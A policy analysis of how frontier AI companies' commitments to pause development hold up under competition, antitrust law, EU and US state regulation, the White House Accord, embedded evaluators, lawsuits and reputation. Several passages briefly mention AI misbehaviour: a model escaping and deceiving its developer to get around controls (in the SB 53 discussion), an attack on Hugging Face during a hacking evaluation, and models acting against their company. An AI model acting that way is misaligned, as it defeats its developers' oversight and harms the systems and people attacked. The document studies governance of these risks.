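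Competing developers need to find out quickly when a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster. If they learn it faster, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firms also need enough trust in each other, because a firm that thinks its rival may never stop has little reason to stop itself. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, since each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

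This is consistent with the result from Armstrong and his co-authors, which concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities. A company can use that knowledge to judge how much it has to gamble to win, but if it knows that the rival has stopped, it can stop too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, pacing (pausing so that safety research can catch up) is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research favours pacing, but it can't rule out a race, even if it advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

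Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. AI companies keep their strongest models internal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, so a race may hinder the observation needed to end it.

Both models assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is, but firms disagree about the danger and may not be able to tell which model describes their situation.

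In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and asks how much one careful company can achieve.

| What the three companies do | Share of computing spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
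| One slows almost to a halt | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All follow a rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

A company that restrains itself alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone. That is still 18 percentage points, which is a lot for a single company. This reduction depends on rivals slowing down in response, and Gan notes that their response depends on the size of the prize for winning.

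Gan's results also suggest a problem with relying on mitigations. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept working at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would have less reason to be cautious if their work were safer, so they would speed up, and the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to make companies race at the assumed speed, so the percentages are not forecasts. When he recalibrated the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a rule binding everyone still lowered that chance to about 4 percent.

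*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that companies respond to each other. In the experiment, human players took their opponent's previous move into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A company that slows down might therefore encourage a rival to be careful, but could be tempted to cut corners once it had fallen behind. The players had far less at stake than an AI company does, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how companies would behave.

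### How marginal risk can lower standards

A company that reasons about marginal risk asks how much its model adds to the danger from existing models. This is a sensible question for one company making one decision, but each release becomes part of the baseline that the next company uses to judge its own model.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, and every developer promises not to raise the existing risk by more than a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the first raises the risk to 1.1 percent and the second to 1.21 percent. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, and after 24 it is almost 10 percent, although everyone has kept the promise. A fixed limit of 1.5 percent would have prevented the fifth release.

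Judging each model by its marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible. If three companies sell equally dangerous models and a criminal needs only one, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent nothing, even though the danger would disappear if all three withdrew theirs.

Safeguards can decline in a similar way. Suppose A's filters block 95 percent of attacks, B's block 90 percent and C's block 80 percent. A relaxes its filters because criminals can already use C's model, and B does the same. C no longer looks unusually careless, so it may relax its filters further. OpenAI's escape clause limits this decline by requiring OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the other developer's. If every developer accepted that condition, none could use the clause to fall below the most careless developer, and that developer couldn't use it to justify weakening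 its own safeguards.

The argument for continuing because of rivals is weakest for the company in the lead, since no rival has yet created the danger. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's old exception depended on a rival being careless, while under the new policy Anthropic could be the first to cross a threshold. He expects the "other guys" to become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead.

Matching clauses could raise standards instead. If all three developers promised to match the best affordable safeguards, B and C would move up to A's 95 percent. A would also have more reason to invest in safety, since it would not fall behind if its rivals had to bear similar costs. But a reluctant company can always argue that a safeguard is too expensive, and companies can't easily see what their rivals are doing.

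Karnofsky regards Anthropic's clauses about competitors mainly as a signal of its intentions. He has more hope in companies competing over the work they publish. If employees who care about safety produce a good risk report at one company, other companies may feel pressure to match it. This pressure would work best on what outsiders can see, which may not be what matters most.

The events of 2026 give only indirect evidence that developers raise or lower their standards in response to one another. Moonshot's aim of not advancing what freely available models could do comes closest to an actual case of marginal reasoning. The clearest example of companies raising standards together came earlier, when, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's first policy got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. In 2026, Meta dropped its "stop development" label two months after Anthropic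 ended its pause commitment, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards when it changed its policy. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the accidents that summer.

### Antitrust limits on agreements to stop

A joint stop could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay better products may be violating it, whatever their motives. A company that decides on its own to stop doesn't have this problem, because it has made no agreement.

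In September 2026, Amodei called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports the reaction of Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce federal antitrust law. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

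Three days later, on 18 September, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, making the users' subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

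The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the government described the request as building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion has some basis, since a slowdown that holds everyone to the same pace keeps the leading companies ahead. But it would do so whether or not their concern about safety was sincere, so this doesn't show that the danger is invented.

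Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation between developers antitrust law already allows. Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. Safety doesn't fit easily into that comparison. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

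The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, found little support for a special exemption. One respondent thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. Several thought the existing rules could handle genuine safety cooperation but wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can, for example, ask the Department of Justice whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. One respondent who wanted guidance also recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

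Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Gan notes that the Department of Justice already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and work on common standards. Companies therefore face less legal risk when they develop shared tests or safeguards than when they agree on how fast to develop AI.

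Antitrust law complicates efforts to get companies to stop together. Unilateral stops and mitigation rules carry little antitrust risk, but they do the least to restrain rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop if others do restrains rivals much better, but a court may treat it as an illegal agreement once the others accept. Verification adds to the risk because competitors may have to share information about their training plans.

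A government could remove most of this risk by ordering the slowdown itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Even the users who sued don't object to companies asking for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But an American law might not reach a developer abroad, which could continue, like C, while the others waited.

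## Whether laws, auditors and public pressure can hold companies to their commitments

The European Union, California and New York all have laws for the most capable AI models, but none specifies a capability level at which a company must stop. The laws mostly hold a company to a standard that it writes itself, so a company that is about to break a commitment can often change it first.

| Mechanism | Can it require a stop? | Can it require mitigations? | Penalty |
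|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | Yes, until the risk is acceptable | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | Only those the company's own framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
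| White House Accord | No | It asks for controls, which are voluntary | None |
| Evaluators working inside companies | No | No | Bad publicity |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to do this in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

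A company that signs agrees to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This covers training as well as release, so it goes further than Google DeepMind's framework, which lets training continue as long as the weights are secure. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it "as necessary", add mitigations, then reassess the risks from the beginning.

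The company decides what counts as acceptable, but the Code limits its discretion:

- It must normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, so there is always another threshold ahead.
- It must leave a safety margin, in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves later or attackers get around the safeguards.
- It must describe in advance, at least in outline, the mitigations each tier would need, and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

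OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no such description for its Critical level.

Before selling a model, the company also sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. In it, the company must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing the conditions is useful because it commits the company to saying what would change its mind. But the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree before selling the model.

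One exemption in the Code is again based on marginal risk. A company need not follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes some sense, because a thief could get a more capable model by downloading it. But open models have lately trailed closed ones by only a few months on hacking tasks, so the rules might soon stop applying to a model that leads today.

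As adopted, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. None of the American measures gives a public authority as much power to order a stop. But this power applies only to models on the European market, so a company that withdrew one could keep training its successor in the United States.

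### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations and the risks of internal use.

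SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a company must do when a model crosses one. A company could probably comply with the law even if its framework never required it to stop, as long as it described its reviews and mitigations and carried them out. If the company does promise in its framework to stop, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking that promise.

The company can also rewrite the promise. It has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release, which would give the public some idea of what had happened. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment, so the change would have been legal under these rules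 even if the pause had been in a legally enforced framework.

SB 53 does more to get information to the government. Companies must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must not make materially misleading statements about such risks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the definition of an incident is narrow. If a model escapes and nobody is hurt, the company may have to report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during a hacking evaluation, might not qualify.

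California's law is stricter on marginal risk than the EU's exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model, so a company can't use that exception to excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

Lawmakers in both states had considered stricter rules. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law requires none. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that companies publish assessments of internal models, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

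New York went further before retreating, with a rule that companies could not have avoided by changing their own policies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, said that a large developer "shall not deploy" a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included most internal use, but not training or testing.

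Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The term "unreasonable risk" did lack specificity, and courts would have had to interpret it with no earlier AI catastrophe to guide them. But the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban instead of making it more specific, and brought the rest of the law close to California's.

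| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a developer that breaks the safety rules | Not provided for | Available to the attorney general | Not provided for |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

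The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still forbids companies to develop or deploy a model unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This is the act's only ban on development or deployment, so New York can object more easily to missing paperwork than to a model's danger. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act and could ask for more, but it has no ban on dangerous deployment to build on.

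### Whether these laws discourage strict promises

A law that enforces companies' own written commitments is hardest on the companies that promise the most. Suppose company A promises in its framework to stop development at a certain threshold, while company B promises to consider further mitigations. If both companies' models cross the threshold and both companies continue, only A has broken the law. A would then have a reason to replace its commitment with one like B's.

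The fines are too small to make much difference either way. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which California's main duties begin. In the earlier invented example, stopping would cost a company $20 billion, while the fines for a thousand separate violations would total at most $1 billion. Fines this small can't make a company keep a promise to stop, and they are also unlikely to deter it from making one. The lawsuit itself might deter such promises, since it would bring bad publicity and could uncover evidence for other people to use in court.

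Companies can limit this legal exposure by keeping their compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a separate document for the same purpose. A company can then put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine. This may encourage strict promises, but it also makes them harder to enforce by law. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies beyond the compliance document. However, a company that sincerely meant a promise and later changed its mind would probably not be penalized, since the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

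There is little sign that these laws caused companies to retreat from their commitments to halt. OpenAI softened its rules in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. Anthropic and Meta softened theirs after the law was enacted, but Anthropic attributed its change to competition and to requirements it could not meet alone. If Anthropic's pause commitment was only in its voluntary policy, SB 53 gave the company little reason to drop that commitment.

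Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard that applies whatever a company's own framework says. New York's original ban would have done this. The European Code partly does, because a company has to justify lax criteria to a regulator and its framework has to be at least as good as the state of the art. Cautious companies would still bind themselves more tightly than careless ones, but there would be less to gain from writing vague commitments.

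### The White House Accord

The US government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

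Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
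4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of these layers includes a condition for stopping. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the accord would require the company to fix them but not to halt training in the meantime. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

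The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

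The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and Stan confirms that the pledges remain voluntary. Still, these are promises to the president with deadlines, and it will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord also acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so, a system for checking mitigations would already exist, but Congress would have to start from scratch on any rule about stopping development.

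### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to give outsiders access before the audit deadlines. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is an improvement on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's misalignment risk, which the company could have blocked. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

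OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

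Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both can see inside the companies they examine, but bank examiners work for regulators, who can restrict a bank's business or close it. Neither AI company has said that its evaluators can block a release or stop a training run. The evaluators' influence comes from publishing, and a company can stop inviting them in.

Publishing can still matter. METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research probably made it harder for the company to deny that it had met its threshold for AI research. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public had to rely on METR's judgment, but that is better than relying on Anthropic's alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued in the spring that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. By the autumn it had found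 at least one organisation it trusted to do such a review.

The European Code gives outside evaluators some rights that don't depend on an invitation. For most models on sale, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning. A company can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days, or take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules. But this part of the Code covers monitoring of models already on the market, so this access comes too late to inform a decision about whether to train or release them.

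### Lawsuits and reputation

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The complaint, as reported, is about harm and carelessness, so OpenAI could face it regardless of what its framework had promised.

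This makes liability different from SB 53. A company can't reduce its responsibility for an accident by softening its policy beforehand, and the old policy might help show that it knew about the danger. Liability also gives a company a reason to set lower thresholds, as in the earlier invented example, because it has to pay for more of the harm.

Lawsuits work best for accidents of moderate size. A company can pay for a break-in, but a pandemic could cost far more than the company is worth, and courts would award any damages only after people had died. A developer that ignores losses it could never pay for will take too little care over the worst risks, the ones that commitments to halt are meant to address. The California case is only weeks old, so nobody knows whether courts will accept the argument.

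Anthropic's change of policy has hurt mainly its reputation. On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

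The statement came nine months after the decision, but at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had just set a price range for its shares. It is too early to say whether the company lost investors, staff or customers because of it. The statement did not lead Anthropic to restore the promise, and it was not aimed at the other companies that weakened their pledges.

That last point is a problem for anyone who hopes reputation will enforce commitments. Anthropic attracted this criticism partly because it had promised more than its rivals and had presented itself as the careful company. A developer that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise. Public anger, like SB 53, is harder on a company that drops a strict promise than on one that promised little, so a cautious executive might decide it is safer to promise little. The remedy is to criticise the companies that never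 promised as well, as campaigns for a general slowdown try to do. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one such campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement.

### What outsiders can check

Regulators, auditors and critics all need to know whether a company has kept its commitments. A stop in training looks easy to check, because the computers are either running the job or not, while the adequacy of safeguards is a matter of judgment. But how easy each is to check also depends on who is checking.

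| What the company says | What the public can check | What an evaluator with inside access can check |
|---|---|---|
| It has not released the model | Nearly everything | Everything, including use by selected customers |
| It has stopped training | Very little without an announcement or a leak | Records of computing jobs, if the evaluator can see all of them |
| Its misuse filters work | How well the public product resists attack | Also whether the filters are on for every user |
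| Its weights are secure | Almost nothing | The controls, and the results of attempted break-ins |
| Its model will not act against it | Published test results | The tests, the training and the model's behaviour inside the company, though no method is settled |

Outsiders can check a misuse filter more easily than a training stop. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but a data centre that has stopped training a new model still uses electricity to answer customers' questions. The public learned of OpenAI's training pause in September from OpenAI itself.

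An evaluator with inside access can verify a stop more easily than a threshold crossing. The company's computing records could confirm a stop within days, whereas METR spent months studying Anthropic's research and still could not be sure whether a threshold had been crossed. But the evaluator would need a clear definition of a stop. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run but continued smaller ones to study its models, and someone who read "stop" strictly could have called that a breach.

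Employees can also provide information, and they too can report a broken commitment to stop more easily than a failure of mitigations. An engineer knows whether a training run is under way and can report it without having to convince anyone that it is dangerous. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who started the run might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Late amendments to the bill removed the special protections for contractors.

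A court would also find it easier to rule on a promise to stop than on a promise of adequate safeguards. A judge could decide whether training continued after a certain date, but would have to choose between experts on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. This gives companies one more reason to prefer the vaguer promise of safeguards.

The advantage lasts only as long as the stop. Nearly every halt commitment ends when the company has adequate safeguards, and an evaluator must then judge whether they are adequate, which is as difficult as it is under a mitigation rule. A company can make that judgment easier by naming specific repairs and tests in advance. OpenAI set such a condition for ending its September pause, and an outside evaluator could have checked it.
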